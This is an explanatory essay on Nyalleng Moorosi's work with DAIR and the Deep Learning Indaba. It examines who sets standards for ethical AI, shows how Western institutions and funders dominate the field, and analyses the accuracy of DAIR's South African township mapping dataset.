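# Nyalleng Moorosi's critique of who defines ethical and beneficial AI

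## Nyalleng Moorosi, DAIR and the debate over who speaks for AI ethics

Nyalleng Moorosi is a computer scientist from Lesotho whose work raises the partly technical, partly political question of who decides what artificial intelligence (AI) is for and by whose values people judge it. She is a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021. She is also a founding member of the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African gathering for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples. DAIR's undated staff biography, *Nyalleng Moorosi*, describes her research as a search for ways to build models that "center populations often regarded as peripheral". For Moorosi those populations are mostly African, and the question of who decides comes up over ethical standards, data and tools, and government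 policy.

She is a different person from Nthati Moorosi, Lesotho's technology minister.

### Terms

*The Ethics of AI Value Chains* (2023) defines AI ethics as a field in which people look for values, principles and methods to guide the use of AI systems. Some of this work is published as frameworks, which are sets of principles or procedures for building and using AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of such documents, found general agreement that AI should be ethical but significant divergences beyond that, both between guidelines and within single ones. Sustainability and solidarity received relatively little attention. Because the frameworks differ and neglect some subjects, it matters who writes them.

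"AI for social good" (AI4SG) is the usual name for projects that apply AI to social problems such as health, education or climate change. In a typical project, researchers at Makerere University in Uganda built a phone app that detects disease in a cassava plant from a picture of its leaves. The label describes what a project intends, and *Funding AI for Good* (2025) points to a growing body of evidence that such projects do not necessarily produce the intended results outside the laboratory. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane goes further in remarks that the AI Now Institute published in 2026. She describes AI for good as a way to paint a positive image of the technology amid public backlash, and calls it naive to tackle complex social problems with tools that already encode inequality.

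A recent survey suggests that researchers use the label "social good" loosely. In *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026) examined 112 papers on "agentic" AI for social good, meaning systems that plan, coordinate or act towards a goal. They found that 82 of the papers (73%) specified no geographic setting, even though the coding accepted a word as vague as "global". Papers on health or the physical environment specified one 37–40% of the time, compared with about 13% for papers on institutions and social policy, where local law and politics matter most. Only 28 papers reported any real-world use or small-scale test. Nemkova and colleagues worked from titles and abstracts, so some projects may have had an intended location that the summary left out. Their results therefore describe how researchers present social good to one another.

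"Global South" is a contested term for formerly colonised or poorer countries, mainly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It is useful shorthand for places where people use AI systems that others designed, but it groups countries that have little in common. Africa alone has more than 2,000 languages. Moorosi's examples come from particular places, so it is better to name Lesotho, South Africa or the African continent where the evidence concerns them.

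### From South African field projects to Google

Early in her career, Moorosi was a senior researcher at South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a state research body, where she built products with government and university partners. *Moorosi, Nyalleng*, a CERN biography from her years at Google, lists projects on rhino poaching with the South African parks service, on public sentiment about elections with the South African Broadcasting Corporation, and on the legacies of spatial apartheid with local academics. Spatial apartheid is the lasting physical separation of South African neighbourhoods by race and wealth that the apartheid state created. Moorosi returned to the subject at DAIR, as part of the team that created a dataset of South African townships.

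In each of these projects, a local institution had a local problem before anyone chose a technique. The projects fit a 2024 description by DS-I Africa, a health data science consortium, which said her work concerns how to build "with and within community". They are not enough, however, to infer her later views.

She then joined Google as a research software engineer and was among the first employees of its African laboratory. Google announced the laboratory, in Accra, Ghana, in June 2018, and cited the first Deep Learning Indaba, which Moorosi had helped to found, as one sign that African machine-learning research was growing. The laboratory officially opened in April 2019. Moustapha Cisse, the Senegalese researcher who led it, told the AFP news agency that AI could be beneficial in Africa "sometimes even more than in other places" (Mensah 2019, *Google takes on 'Africa's challenges' with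 first AI centre in Ghana*).

Around the time of the lab's opening, Moorosi gave CNN the remark for which the press most often quoted her. *A look at Google's first Artificial Intelligence lab for Africa in Ghana* (Taylor, 2019) reports her saying that AI works on the data people feed into it and therefore sometimes shows a bias that leaves out some of its users. The exact wording is second-hand and may be partly CNN's, but the rest of the remark sounds more like speech. She said that people who build something have in mind the world they know and their own neighbourhood, and forget that a successful product may end up "deployed to foreign neighbourhoods". Her remedy was to have diverse teams work on the algorithms. *Nyalleng puts Lesotho on the map*, in the Lesotho newspaper The Reporter, carries largely the same text as Taylor's article, so the two count as one piece of evidence. She made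 a similar point in Techpoint Africa's *How Google is driving artificial intelligence for Africa by Africans*, saying that the more diverse the data, the more accurately an algorithm represents the people it is for.

The technical part of the remark is sound. Engineers usually train a program to make as few errors as possible across all its examples, so a group that supplies few examples has little influence on the result. Suppose that a set of 100 test photographs has 98 faces from Europe and two from southern Africa, and that the program identifies 95% of the European faces correctly and half of the southern African ones. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 50%, or about 94%. A developer who looks only at that figure would think the program works. But in Maseru, Lesotho's capital, where nearly every face is southern African, the program would be right only about half the time.

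Moorosi's comment about neighbourhoods adds a point about who is on the team. Better sampling can repair the data, but somebody first has to think of Maseru, and Moorosi argues that a team drawn from one place tends not to.

Even so, in 2019 it was a mild claim. Moorosi was speaking as a Google engineer at the launch of a Google laboratory, and her employer could agree with all of it. Cisse was also telling reporters that most of the people who advance the field work in Western countries. The remark did not address who chooses what to build, or whether some products should exist at all. Alex Hanna, a sociologist who also left Google for DAIR, later described a limit of the argument for representative data in an interview for Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*. Darker-skinned women might consent to the use of their photographs so that a recognition system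 works as well on them as on anyone else, but its owner could still use the improved system in racist or sexist ways.

According to DS-I Africa, Moorosi first worked at Google with Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group at the time, and later with its Ethical AI team, which Gebru had co-led until December 2020. Moorosi's published biographies give neither a date nor a reason for her move to DAIR, so calling it a protest would be a guess.

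### Why Gebru founded DAIR

Sources give different reasons for Gebru's departure from Google. DAIR states on its staff page that Google fired her for raising issues of discrimination in the workplace. SiliconANGLE's *AI researcher Timnit Gebru launches Distributed AI Research Institute* (2021) links the dismissal to a research paper on the dangers of large text-processing models, which managers had asked her to retract. The accounts are compatible, and in both, Google did not welcome the work or complaints of a researcher it employed.

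Timnit Gebru announced DAIR on 2 December 2021, the anniversary of her exit from Google. She told *Wired*, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, that she no longer wanted to fight from within a company and hoped to prove that an independent institute could run on "a different set of incentive structures". In DAIR's launch statement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she said that researchers around the world should be able to set their own agenda and do work rooted in their communities and lived experience. She also objected to accounts of AI that make it seem inevitable and beyond human control. DAIR calls such accounts "dominant narratives", meaning widely repeated stories about what AI is for and where it is heading, which usually start with large technology companies. The institute has since published a series of speculative essays meant to shift attention away from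 them.

Hanna has said the research is supposed to start from people whom the technology industry has typically excluded, among them Black and indigenous people, low-income people, disabled people and people in the Global South. Machine-learning researchers like to ask early on whether a result generalises. Gebru argues in Communications of the ACM that those who start from that question end up with something that works well for nobody, and that it is better to do something meaningful in one setting and let the effects spread. Moorosi's warning about foreign neighbourhoods describes the same failure from the perspective of the people it affects. Their remedies differ somewhat, though. In 2019 Moorosi proposed widening the team that builds the general product, while Gebru would begin with a particular community and may never build a general product.

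DAIR's foundation funding raises the question of how independent it is. The Next Web's *Can Timnit Gebru's new lab challenge big tech's control over AI research?* (2021) reported that DAIR began with $3.7 million from foundations. Its launch funders were the Ford Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Center and the Open Society Foundation. When Communications of the ACM suggested to Gebru that technology executives support or even lead most philanthropic organisations, she replied that most of DAIR's grants came without restrictions, but that she did not know how long this would last and wanted other sources of revenue. Foundation money still matters to DAIR, and MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* records a general operating grant of $800,000 in 2025.

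DAIR is an American nonprofit with American funders, so critics can ask it the same question it asks others. Its best reply is that its staff are distributed, as its name suggests. A 2025 paper lists Canada and Lesotho as the locations of its two DAIR researchers, Moorosi and her colleague Raesetje Sefala. DAIR still depends on foundations, but some of the people who choose its research problems are outside the United States.

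### The Deep Learning Indaba

The Indaba addresses the same problem in a different way and on a much larger scale. "Indaba" is an isiZulu word for an important community meeting. About 300 people attended the first one, in 2017, at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. For the 2025 meeting, in Rwanda, the organisers accepted about 1,300 of nearly 3,000 applicants.

Neither the organisers' event page nor Vukosi Marivate's (2026) account, *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people*, gives an attendance figure for the eighth Indaba, which ran from 2 to 7 August 2026 at Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos, Nigeria. In their guidance for applicants, the organisers say that demand far exceeds the number of places and that everyone must apply, including those who pay. Marivate, a co-founder who sat on the board until December 2025, counts local chapters, known as IndabaX,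 in 47 of Africa's 55 countries. He describes the Indaba's purpose much as Moorosi does, saying that Africans should shape the research and infrastructure of AI as well as consume its products.

The Deep Learning Indaba's theme in Lagos was "Sovereign Intelligence", which it defines as Africa's ability to build, steward and understand its own systems, data and scientific direction. Google Research and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and Google staff led several of the tutorials and workshops. Gebru founded DAIR to get away from that kind of influence, while the Indaba's organisers accept the money and have used it to build a larger community than DAIR could fund. Moorosi belongs to both, which suggests that she does not consider corporate sponsorship always disqualifying, though she may simply think the trade-off is worthwhile.

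DAIR and the Indaba also share people. Sefala won the best poster prize at the 2018 Indaba and later became DAIR's first research fellow, and another DAIR researcher has served as an Indaba trustee.

### Who is speaking

Moorosi has published little under her name alone, so readers can easily credit her with the opinions of people around her. She speaks for herself in a few interviews and public remarks. In 2019 she said that biased data make biased systems and that narrow teams overlook distant users. In 2025 she gave her views on African policy.

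Moorosi's sharper criticism of the field was written with co-authors. *AI for Whom?* (Moorosi, Sefala and Luccioni, 2023), a workshop paper, questions how researchers define and practise AI for social good. *Bridging the Gap* (Luccioni, Pistilli and colleagues, 2025) connects ethical concerns about AI with its environmental harms. Moorosi is the first of three authors on the earlier paper and the last of four on the later one. In computer science the first author usually did most of the work, so *AI for Whom?* is the better guide to her thinking. Its arguments still belong to all three authors, as the township dataset belongs to the whole team that made it.

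The broadest claims, that AI is not inevitable and that research needs freedom from large technology companies, come from DAIR as an organisation. Moorosi chose to work there and presumably agrees with much of this. But the launch statement quotes Gebru and the heads of four funders and does not mention Moorosi.

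## Who sets the standard for ethical and beneficial AI

*AI for Whom?* takes up the question of standards in projects that set out to do good, which seem to need it least. Moorosi and colleagues wrote the paper for a 2023 workshop on computational sustainability at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their practical suggestions are that project teams connect with the disciplines relevant to their problem and pay more attention to the constraints and setting in which people will use a system. Their larger proposal is to refocus the whole field of AI for social good on sustainability, so that it takes its own impacts into account.

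This would require teams to show more. A team can claim "social good" just by picking a worthy subject, such as food or health. To claim sustainability, it also has to account for the project's downsides and give some reason to think the benefits will last.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Luccioni and colleagues explain sustainability, starting with two definitions from 1987. The United Nations' Brundtland Report called development sustainable if it meets present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The economist Edward Barbier described three pillars, environmental, social and economic, and argued that development is sustainable only when it satisfies all three at once. AI researchers usually use "sustainability" to mean the environmental pillar alone, and often only carbon emissions.

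For the Ugandan cassava app, a carbon estimate would cover the electricity for training and running the model, and so small an app would probably pass. An assessor using the social pillar would ask whether farmers without a smartphone fall further behind, and one using the economic pillar would ask who will pay for updates when the grant runs out. The pillars can also conflict. Luccioni and colleagues point out that developers of precision agriculture emphasise efficiency and crop yields, although their systems may replace migrant workers who harvest by hand. Barbier's scheme doesn't include a way to weigh a larger harvest against a lost job, so somebody still has to decide which matters more.

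Other researchers have since tried to turn similar ideas into a test. *Impact Matters!* (2026) sets out a method for auditing individual AI projects against sustainability and the public interest, partly because many "AI for good" projects already in use have never been evaluated for their actual effects. In *Reframing Impact AI for Good*, Birhane (2026) accuses Microsoft and Google of trading on social-good initiatives while worsening inequality and environmental destruction. If she is right, a project could pass such an audit and still improve the reputation of a company whose main business would fail it.

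### Western moral theories and four themes

Luccioni and colleagues write that AI ethics, for lack of a consensus, "often applies Western moral theories". They name utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total well-being they produce; egalitarianism, which is concerned with inequality and those who are worse off; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character. They object that utility is hard to quantify, that it is hard to compare who is worse off, and that cultures define virtues differently. Only the last objection concerns culture. Utility is as hard to measure in Maseru as in Boston. The passage therefore shows that the theories are hard to apply, which is a different fault from being parochial.

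Luccioni and colleagues make a better cultural argument about the environment. Published AI principles mostly ignore the environment, and one explanation is that traditional Western ethics values human beings above other living things. Another is that the people who wrote the principles had little research on AI's environmental effects to use. Luccioni and colleagues recommend drawing on other traditions, including Confucian ethics, Māori principles and Ubuntu, a southern African ethic that understands a person through relationships with others. They do not work through a case in which Ubuntu and utilitarianism lead to different judgments of the same AI system, so it is hard to tell how much the change of theory would alter in practice.

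The rest of *Bridging the Gap* follows four themes through principles, research and regulation.

| Theme | Problem | What Luccioni and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | Developers treat a large dataset as if it represented the world | Include non-Western ethics; test models on different human and non-human populations; fit governance to local culture and geography |
| Evaluation | Public rankings mostly reward accuracy | Assess ethical and environmental effects together, in research and in regulation |
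| Transparency | Developers rarely disclose emissions | Publish social and environmental costs; require audits of systems in use |
| Power | Few organisations can afford to train large models | Take equity into account in design trade-offs; involve affected communities in governance |

On transparency, two researchers asked more than 500 AI paper authors for the information needed to estimate carbon footprints and received 95 answers. On generalizability, the best example is solar geoengineering, a proposal to cool the planet by reflecting more sunlight, which researchers study partly with AI models. The ideal amount of reflection differs by region, and a level that suits the continental United States could bring drought to West Africa. Even with better data and a perfectly accurate model, someone would have to decide whose climate to optimise.

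The recommendations are much less specific. Luccioni and colleagues criticise existing ethical frameworks as too abstract for engineers to apply, but the recommendation to "make equity-informed trade-offs" is also too abstract.

### Who pays for an English-language model

*Bridging the Gap* quotes a question from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others about large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of it. The question is whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be underwater by 2100, or the 800,000 people in Sudan harmed by floods, to suffer the environmental damage from ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

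The argument starts with developers' assumption of generalizability, that a model with enough training data will represent the world well enough to be useful for almost anything. This leads them to make models bigger, which takes more energy and more computing power than most organisations can afford. Most of the few that can afford it are in rich countries, and they collect the text that is easiest to find, much of it English, so English speakers get the best service. The energy use also produces emissions that affect the climate everywhere, and rising seas and extreme weather do the most harm in countries that emitted very little.

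As an argument about fairness, this holds even if AI's share of global emissions is small, because the people harmed are not the people who benefit. It cannot show that any particular model caused any particular flood. The part about benefits has weakened since 2021, because the large models now on sale work in many languages, though not equally well.

How worrying the argument is depends on the size of the emissions, and *Bridging the Gap* contains a serious error about them. Luccioni and colleagues write that training BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, emitted 626,155 pounds (about 284 tonnes) of carbon dioxide, citing a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues. Strubell's table gives that figure for a neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many model designs to find a good one. The table's estimate for training BERT once is about 1,438 pounds, or two-thirds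 of a tonne, so the figure in *Bridging the Gap* is more than 400 times too high.

The mistake does not affect the question of who bears the burden, but it makes the figure an unreliable measure of how large that burden is. *Bridging the Gap* includes a more useful number about BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training accounted for only about half of BLOOM's emissions when researchers included idle energy, deployment and hardware manufacturing, so estimates that cover only training can be far too low.

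The Maldives example also shows a gap in Luccioni and colleagues' answer to the question of who should decide. They write that the populations who will use a tool are often the best judges of trade-offs such as accuracy against efficiency, but an islander who loses a house to the sea may never have used the tool. Their advice on governance goes further and would involve people from the communities and areas concerned. Following this advice could give people on the other side of the world a say over an American company's model, but they do not explain how that would work.

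Existing law requires little of AI developers on sustainability, though more than *Bridging the Gap* acknowledges. Citing texts from 2022 and 2023, Luccioni and colleagues write that the European Union's AI Act has no official provisions on sustainability. The final Act of 2024 has several, so the claim was already out of date when the essay appeared in 2025. Article 40 requires the European Commission to request technical standards for reducing the energy and other resources that high-risk AI systems consume. Under Annex XI, developers of general-purpose models must document known or estimated energy consumption, with an exemption for some open-source models. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct that cover environmental sustainability. These provisions are arguably weak, because the Act sets no limit on a model's energy use, and developers must give the documentation to regulators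 only on request and don't have to publish it.

### Where the research comes from

Publication records offer one way to check whether Western institutions dominate AI ethics. Abdullah Hasan Safir and colleagues studied where nearly 6,000 AI ethics publications from 1960 to 2024 came from, who cited whom and who worked together. According to Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025), 44 of the top 50 institutions by research output were in Europe or North America, four were in Australia and two in Asia. None was in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa, or the Middle East and North Africa. Safir and colleagues call this epistemic injustice, the unfair treatment of people as sources of knowledge.

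The imbalance is striking, but a list of the top 50 covers only the largest producers. If 200 African universities had each published three papers, none might appear on it. Counting papers since 1960 also favours institutions that started early. There are signs of recent change. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of research on whether automated decisions treat people fairly, sorted papers by the country of the first author's institution. Only about 5% came from the Global South in earlier years. The review reports an "almost 20% uptick" in 2023, which probably means the share reached nearly a fifth. It may have undercounted papers from the Global South, since databases can miss regional journals.

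Publishing more papers does not necessarily bring more influence. In *Connected, but on whose terms?*, Steinert, Reyes-González and Tavares traced co-authorship in AI research across 185 countries from 2015 to 2024. They found that participation had widened but the hierarchy persisted, with new centres concentrating activity within their own subregions. *Whose fairness?* (2026) cites a similar pattern in AI research for the life sciences, where Asia publishes the most but North America and Europe have a disproportionate share of the papers in highly ranked outlets.

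All of these studies count addresses, which are poor evidence of anyone's values. Moorosi lives in Lesotho and works for an American nonprofit, so her papers could count as Northern or Southern depending on the coder's rule. For *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025) interviewed 20 people who work on AI ethics and global politics. Ten were at institutions in North America or Europe, but all 18 who reported an ethnicity or country of origin had roots in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The interviewees are not typical of the field, because the researchers sought out people who write about global politics, but their employers' locations would still be a misleading guide to their backgrounds.

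The values researchers express in their papers are more informative. *Bridging the Gap* describes a 2022 study in which Birhane and others identified 59 values in machine-learning papers from leading conferences. Authors mostly emphasised technical progress, quantitative evidence and novelty. Privacy and doing good appeared in only a fraction of papers, and none of the 59 values explicitly concerned environmental sustainability. These priorities look like those of a profession rather than peculiarly Western ones, and a researcher in Nairobi who wants a paper accepted at the same conferences has good reason to adopt them.

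In Radiya-Dixit and Christin's interviews, a researcher in Latin America whom they call Gabriela described this pressure. She said that authors in the United States can leave their country out of a paper, just as web addresses there do, while she must name hers and explain why anyone else should care. Another interviewee, a South Asian academic in North America, had found that reviewers no longer make such demands. Still, unlike a count of institutions, Gabriela's account shows how a concentration of journals and reviewers can affect what people write, wherever they were born.

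One can also doubt that any of this matters much outside universities. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes accepts that prestigious publications neglect non-Western countries, and asks in what field that has ever been false. But he does not believe their writers are defining a new world order. He says nobody put them in charge and they simply assume that they are. This is a fair answer to the grander claims in Safir's paper, but it goes too far if it means that academic ethics has no effect, since the AI Act draws on broad ethical principles of the kind these scholars discuss. Still, lawmakers chose which principles to use, and counting publications does not measure their influence.

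### The term "Global South" and the influence of funders

Radiya-Dixit and Christin found that the phrase "Global South," which critics of Western dominance usually use when calling for those countries to have a greater voice, can itself carry stereotypes. Their interviewees said that it lumps very different countries together, implies that they are behind in AI and its regulation, suggests that their people do not understand technology, and portrays them as a market for products from elsewhere. A South African government researcher, whom they call Palesa, said of China that "their Global South and our Global South is not the same," noting that China belongs to the Global South but also decides much about the internet cables it provides in Africa.

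The sample was small and, by the researchers' own account, biased towards highly educated English speakers, so it cannot show how common these views are. But the findings do indicate that people who dislike the term may still need it. Eighteen of the 20 had used it in their public writing, only two of them in an openly critical way. An Ethiopian researcher in Europe said it gave him a better chance of getting Westerners' attention. In a later policy brief, *Moving Beyond the Term “Global South” in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025), Radiya-Dixit and Christin advise against looking for a replacement, because "Majority World" would probably acquire the same associations. They recommend naming particular places and communities, and using specific frameworks, such as anti-caste thought or Indigenous justice, to connect them.

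They also recommend new sources of money, because funders help to decide what counts as good before a project begins. In *Funding AI for Good*, Lin and colleagues read 35 funding documents and found that some leaned towards what the technology can do, while others gave more weight to understanding the social problem. Applicants who need a grant have to write a proposal that fits the funder's approach.

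An academic in South Africa, called Ayanda in the interviews, said that researchers want to keep a technology company happy even when its money is a gift, and that development agencies expect researchers to include the agencies' own priorities. Ayanda gave the example of climate research, where a foreign funder tends to think about cutting carbon emissions, while a local one might start from the fact that the largest emitters are not in Africa and look for measures that also give local communities more power. Both projects would count as AI for good and would be about sustainability, so refocusing the field on sustainability, as Moorosi and colleagues propose, would not by itself free it from its funders' influence.

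### Universal principles and local judgement

Mdhlane and Masisi take the critique furthest in *From epistemic injustice to epistemic justice*. They argue that the usual frameworks for governing AI reproduce digital colonialism, although they are presented as neutral and universal. As an alternative they propose "epistemic sovereignty", which roughly means that communities would rely on their own knowledge and decide for themselves what counts as knowledge.

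There are still good reasons to want universal principles. One of Radiya-Dixit and Christin's Brazilian interviewees described unlawful arrests after police used facial recognition at a New Year celebration in Copacabana. The people arrested would have an equally valid complaint in London or Lagos, and they may need an outside standard to press it against their own government. "Local values" can also be the values of whoever is powerful locally. Another Brazilian said that Black Brazilians are often closer in experience to lower castes in India than to the white elite of São Paulo.

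The critics also need a universal principle. Their complaint about the Maldives holds only if the same standard of fairness applies to an islander and a software company thousands of miles away. If each culture had only its own idea of fairness, the company could answer that its culture saw no problem.

The best reply is that people can share a principle and still disagree about what it requires. A Nigerian interviewee called Kwali described privacy and data protection as an agenda that the Global North had pushed on the South, but also said that people there do care about privacy, though they may worry about it on behalf of a mother, siblings or neighbours. Suppose an app asks permission to copy a user's contacts. A rule based on individual consent is satisfied when the user agrees, even though the mother and neighbours whose numbers are in the phone never had a choice. Whoever drafts the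 law decides whether it protects only the user's privacy or theirs as well.

The published guidelines fit this pattern. Luccioni and colleagues report that the 2019 survey of 84 sets of AI principles found very limited convergence. That reading is harsh, since the same five values, among them transparency, fairness and privacy, appeared in more than half of the documents, though the documents interpreted them differently. The survey also found that African and South American countries were represented only through international organisations. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 member states adopted in 2021, has since given African governments a formal part in a global text, but adopting a text gives them much less influence than drafting it or deciding what it means in a particular case.

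Few of the critics want to give up on common standards. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, still wants a global ethics, but a more inclusive and open one. Luccioni and colleagues say they want to improve existing principles rather than discard them, although they doubt that a universal approach can exist. Their two positions are consistent if they mean that no single procedure will suit every place, but some basic protections should hold everywhere. A hard case remains when a government calls mass facial recognition its community's interpretation of safety. Someone outside the government would need the power to overrule it, and *Bridging the Gap* does not say who.

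## Who builds the data and tools: township maps and African languages

South Africa's census maps put townships in the same category as suburbs, "formal residential". Townships are the areas on the outskirts of towns and cities where the apartheid state forced Black, Indian and Coloured people (the South African term for people of mixed ancestry) to live on small plots. According to MIT Technology Review's *How satellite images and AI could help fight spatial apartheid* (2024), the government uses the census to allocate public spending, so the category in effect hides townships among much richer places, and their residents miss out on clinics, schools and parks. This may overstate the effect of one label, since a census also collects household information that an analyst could use to find poor areas. But if the official map doesn't mark townships, it is hard to work out how much land they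 have or how fast they are growing.

Raesetje Sefala, who grew up in a township in Limpopo province, set out to map townships. Moorosi hired her at the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research in 2018 and now co-advises her at DAIR. *Constructing a Visual Dataset to Study the Effects of Spatial Apartheid* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) presented the resulting dataset. Moorosi is the fourth of the paper's five authors and is listed under Google Research, her employer at the time. Google was also one of the funders. DAIR now maintains the dataset, but most of the work began before DAIR existed.

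### How the team built the dataset

The team started with 6,768 satellite images from the South African National Space Agency, which cover all nine provinces from 2006 to 2017. They labelled only the 550 images from 2011, because their land-use data came from that year. Each pixel in those images covers about ten metres of ground.

They then took the census agency's map of 103,576 small areas, most with 100 to 250 households. The agency had drawn each area as a polygon and given it one of 11 land uses, such as farm, village or industrial area. To separate townships from suburbs, the team recruited ten graduate students who between them had grown up in all nine provinces. Each student reviewed all 1,655 places in the formal residential category and marked those they believed were townships, often after asking relatives or people who lived there. The team labelled a place a township if at least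 three students marked it, or if one did and Wikipedia also listed it.

This step is the project's best support for Moorosi's 2019 remark that people build for the neighbourhoods they know. A team in California could have obtained the same images but would have had no relatives to ask.

Finally, the team used a list of about 12.5 million building locations from Eskom, the state electricity company, and the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research. They drew a circle around each building, gave it the land use of the surrounding area, and labelled everything outside the circles "background". They sized every circle to cover an average suburban house and its yard, so the map probably exaggerates how much land a small house standing alone in a village occupies.

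Sefala and colleagues compare their budget with that of a land-cover map of the Chesapeake Bay area in the United States, which cost $1.3 million and covers an area about a seventh the size of South Africa. They spent two years on theirs, with a scholarship, a research award and computing credits from Google, support from DAIR, and a graphics card that Sefala had won at the Indaba.

### Accuracy and chance

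An earlier experiment, now of historical interest, is a good way to learn how to read the results. For a master's thesis, Sefala (2020), in *Using satellite images and computer vision*, trained a model to sort clusters of buildings into 12 classes. It reached an accuracy of 57.45% and a Cohen's kappa of 0.4326. Kappa corrects accuracy for lucky guesses:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

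Observed agreement is the accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's answer matches the label. Chance agreement is the share that would match if the model gave its answers at random, each as often as it does now. If c is chance agreement, the thesis figures give 0.4326 = (0.5745 − c) / (1 − c). This simplifies to 0.5674c = 0.1419, so c is about 0.25. The model's accuracy is therefore 43% of the way from 25% to 100%. With 12 equally common classes, chance agreement would be about 8%, so a few classes must have been much more common than the rest.

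The same calculation helps interpret the 2021 results. While building the dataset, Sefala and colleagues tested a model on 19 images from five provinces and revised the labels after each round. The last column below is calculated from the other figures.

| Labels | Classes | Accuracy | Kappa | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-use polygons only | 12 | 61% | 0.0151 | about 60% |
| Polygons and buildings | 12 | 92.94% | 0.6299 | about 81% |
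| Polygons and buildings, merged classes | 4 | 96.14% | 0.7578 | about 84% |

The first model had learned almost nothing. Farmland made up 57% of its training pixels, so it could score 61% by predicting "farm" most of the time. Adding the buildings improved the model a great deal. The team then merged the classes, because even a person would struggle to tell a farmhouse from a smallholding in a satellite image. "Wealthy" now covers suburbs, smallholdings and farms, and "non-wealthy" covers townships, informal settlements, villages and collective living quarters. The other two classes are non-residential buildings and background.

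Sefala and colleagues then ran a harder test on a larger sample of 100 images. Neighbouring pixels look alike, so a test is easier if the model has trained on another part of the same neighbourhood. One precaution, described in *Context-Aware Slum Mapping in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2026), is to keep each mapped area entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Sefala and colleagues went further by training on eight provinces and testing on the ninth. The better of their two models reached an accuracy of 81–86% and a kappa of 0.75–0.81, depending on the province. This is good evidence that it had learned something about South African neighbourhoods in general.

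The nine results are weaker evidence that a finished map would be right. They all imply a chance agreement of 25%, which is what four equally common classes would give, but 97.61% of the pixels in the full dataset are background. If the model mistook only 1% of background for wealthy housing, a typical set of 10,000 pixels would include about 98 false wealthy pixels in addition to the 118 real ones.

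The estimates of change over time are the least reliable. The team trained a model on 2011 data from Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg, and ran it on images from 2017. It classified about 60% of the newly developed land as wealthy housing and 30% as non-wealthy, which fits other research on construction in the province. But only about 45% of wealthy pixels were still classified as wealthy six years later. Neighbourhoods rarely change that fast, so much of the apparent change is probably error. Sefala and colleagues had no 2017 labels to check the results against, and they call them preliminary.

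### Local categories are still choices

The four classes are still in use. *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Dataset* (Sefala, 2024) published them, counting farms as wealthy and villages as non-wealthy. The team had looked at property prices, and farms sell for much more than township houses. But many people who live on farms don't own them, and a farm worker's cottage counts as wealthy. Sefala and colleagues acknowledge that some township households are now well off, and argue that if a whole township became rich, it would start to look like a suburb.

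Merging the classes also undid part of the students' work. A planner can use the four-class map to tell poor areas from rich ones, which is an improvement on the census category, but still cannot pick out townships because they are now grouped with villages and informal settlements. Local researchers made these decisions for sensible technical reasons, but a farm worker in another province had no more say in them than in the census agency's decisions.

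DAIR offers a partial remedy, which is more than most dataset owners do. Visitors to an online map of the dataset can report a neighbourhood they think has the wrong label. This works for a resident who sees a township marked as a suburb, but is less suited to one who thinks farms should not count as wealthy at all, because that complaint is about the category. DAIR also controls who can have the data. Access is free for non-commercial purposes, but applicants must fill in a form. Sefala and colleagues wanted the form because insurers, lenders, police forces or armies could use the map against the people in it.

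### What people have done with the map

The best-documented use dates from January 2024, when DAIR shared the data with the Human Sciences Research Council, a South African policy research body. MIT Technology Review reported that the council was using the data to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment programmes, though this does not show that any budget changed. There was also a 2023 machine-learning competition, CodaLab's *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Machine Learning Challenge*, which lists Moorosi as one of the data's four creators.

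When the magazine reported on the work, Sefala also hoped to use it to push the government into labelling townships and to help Ndifuna Ukwazi, a Cape Town group that campaigns for affordable housing on public land. The magazine reported the team's finding that over 70% of South African land is vacant, but the dataset's background class includes any land without buildings, such as fields and mountains. Ndifuna Ukwazi's own map, which took five years of research, shows 2,700 parcels of vacant or underused public land in Cape Town, which is closer to what a housing campaign needs.

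Nearly three years later, there seems to be no public record of officials changing the census category or basing a housing or health decision on the dataset. The project has so far produced better evidence, which a government can ignore. Sefala has used the research in public debate, and DAIR quotes her telling Al Jazeera that townships are still expanding with plots about as small as under apartheid.

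### DAIR's case for small language tools

DAIR makes a similar argument about language. One piece in its series *Possible Futures* describes an imagined internet where grandmothers tell family stories to relatives far away. Many African grandmothers would need it to work in a low-resource language, one with little digital text or speech for training AI systems.

DAIR's practical effort is the Huniki Federation, a group of small language-technology organisations that includes Lesan, Ghana NLP, Khaya AI and Lelapa. They plan to share data and resources while staying independent, and to sell their tools through a single interface that runs on their own small data centre. According to DAIR's *Huniki Federation*, building "one giant model for everything" concentrates power in a few companies and places, gives most people inferior products and takes investment away from local firms. Neither DAIR's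 description of the federation nor the MacArthur Foundation's profile of it mentions Moorosi, so she may not share this view.

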